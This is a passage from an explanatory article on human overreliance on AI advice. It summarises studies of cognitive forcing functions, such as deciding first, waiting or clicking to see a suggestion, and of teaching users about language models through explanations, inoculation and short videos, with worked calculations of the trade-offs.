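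(average without the button − average with the button) ÷ share who click

or 0.4 ÷ 0.5, which is 0.8 points. Requiring everyone to click makes the comparison simpler still, since the skeptical and the trusting then use the tool alike. Liao and Sundar's design includes such a group, so comparing it with the group that had no tool avoids the selection problem. But requiring a click doesn't guarantee that people read what appears.

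The experiment also used only wrong answers, so a tool that made people distrust everything would have looked just as successful as one that exposed errors. The next step would be to offer the same button with correct answers. If the tool showed good evidence for those answers, people who clicked should trust them more.

### Requiring users to think first

Designers can go further and build some effort into the task itself. A *cognitive forcing function* interrupts quick, habitual decisions and makes people think. One example is a checklist that a doctor completes before making a diagnosis. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three of these functions with a simulated AI that wasn't a language model. The 199 participants looked at pictures of meals, picked out the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and chose a similar-tasting replacement with fewer. The AI misidentified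 the ingredient a quarter of the time.

In the first forcing design, participants made their own choice before seeing the AI's suggestion and could then change it. In the second, they waited 30 seconds for the suggestion, and in the third they saw it only if they clicked a button. Participants using the ordinary designs saw the suggestion and an explanation immediately, sometimes with a statement of the AI's confidence. The table shows the results for finding the ingredient. The bottom row is calculated from the accuracy figures above it and isn't in the paper.

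| | No AI | Ordinary designs | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted the AI's wrong suggestions | – | 64% | 48% |
| Accuracy when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Accuracy on all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Accuracy when the AI was right (calculated) | About 40% | About 72% | About 67% |

Overreliance clearly fell when people were forced to think, but their overall accuracy didn't improve. This may be because a gain and a loss nearly canceled out. Accuracy rose by 19 percentage points on the quarter of questions that the AI got wrong and fell by about five on the rest. The fall is only an estimate from rounded averages and could be due to chance. If it is real and people behaved the same way with a better AI, forcing them to think would reduce overall accuracy once the AI was right more than about 80% of the time.

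Thinking first also takes time. Suppose a chatbot makes users wait 30 seconds for each answer and is wrong 5% of the time, so that they receive one wrong answer per ten minutes of waiting. If the delay cut acceptance of wrong answers by the same 16 percentage points, it would prevent about one accepted error per hour of waiting. That could be worthwhile when users are asking about drug doses, but would hardly be worthwhile when they want film recommendations.

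People also liked the forcing designs less and found them more complex. Those who trusted and liked a system more tended to do worse when its suggestion was wrong, so a company that chose its interface by user ratings could drop the features that prevent errors. The designs also helped some people more than others. When the AI was wrong, only people who enjoy effortful thinking got significantly better at choosing both the right ingredient and the best replacement (11% correct with the forcing designs against 2% with the ordinary ones). For the others, accuracy rose from 3% to 6%, which could be chance. Both groups did get better at finding the ingredient.

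Language models are a harder test for forcing functions because they can generate arguments against the user's answer. In Jones and colleagues' study, all participants answered the questions before talking to the AI, yet most of those who were unsure and got no feedback still gave in to it. Committing to an answer first clearly wasn't enough, though we can't tell how much it helped because every participant did it. Making people ask for the AI's answer may not help much either. In Marcoccia and colleagues' experiments, people who had to request advice said "I don't know" about as rarely as those who always had it on the screen.

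Researchers are trying to adapt cognitive forcing functions to written advice. In one condition of *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, the model gives its reasoning but leaves users to work out the answer. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) applies forcing functions to the plans that an AI writing assistant proposes. This makes sense because a mistake in the plan can spread through the whole text. *Is That Clear?* (2026) cites evidence that questions prompting users to reason about a model's answer can help them recognize flawed claims. Such questions may have an advantage over a fixed delay because they can direct attention to the doubtful part of the answer.

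### Teaching people about language models

Companies, schools and employers can try to prepare users beforehand instead of interrupting them at every answer. The shortest lesson is a paragraph about how the system works. Li and Aral showed some participants the explanation that Google provided with its AI summaries, which described the use of high-quality web results as a way to reduce hallucinations. On average, the explanation had no effect on trust, but it increased trust among people who had never used generative AI and so had the least experience to judge it by. An explanation from an independent teacher might well have lowered their trust.

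A lesson can also warn people in advance that AI is an unreliable source, a method psychologists call *inoculation*. In the experiments with the misleading article, inoculation lowered people's general trust in AI-generated information but didn't significantly reduce the article's influence on their reasoning. Correcting the article's specific claims afterward did reduce that influence, but only the two measures together removed it completely. A correction requires somebody who already knows what is wrong, so it suits a widely shared falsehood better than an answer only one user will see. Judged only by a questionnaire on trust, the inoculation would have looked like a success, so evaluations of training also need to measure its effect on reasoning.

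Chen and colleagues used longer lessons, videos of just under five minutes that presented models as machines, tools or companions and explained how models learn from data. In the first study, participants rated their trust in models' output from 1 to 7. The tool group averaged 4.77 and the companion group 4.31, with the other groups in between. The companion group attributed the most mental capacities to models but trusted their output least, which is more evidence against the idea that people trust a model because it seems to have a mind.

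In the second study, people agreed with Theta between 74% and 77% of the time, whichever video they watched and even if they watched none. Those who watched the machine video were more selective, though. They accepted 57% of Theta's contradictory answers, compared with roughly 64% in the other groups, and slightly more of its consistent answers than the other groups did. This selectivity couldn't improve their accuracy in the experiment, because contradictory answers were right as often as consistent ones. It would help in everyday use if contradictory answers are more likely to be wrong there.

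In the first study, people who watched the machine video felt more positive about language models than people who saw no video, and more confident that they could get models to do what they wanted. A lesson can therefore make people both more willing to use a model and more critical of certain answers. But the participants answered the questions soon after watching, and the researchers didn't test whether the effect would last.

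Learning what kinds of mistakes models make may be more useful than a general warning. People who knew some of the technical terms did better against the warm chatbot's errors, but they may have been better informed generally, so this doesn't show that teaching the terms would help. A trial of training should have people practice on a mixture of right and wrong answers, with errors about as frequent as in current models, and test them again weeks later on new subjects. If people reject more wrong answers the second time, the researchers should also count how many more right answers they reject.
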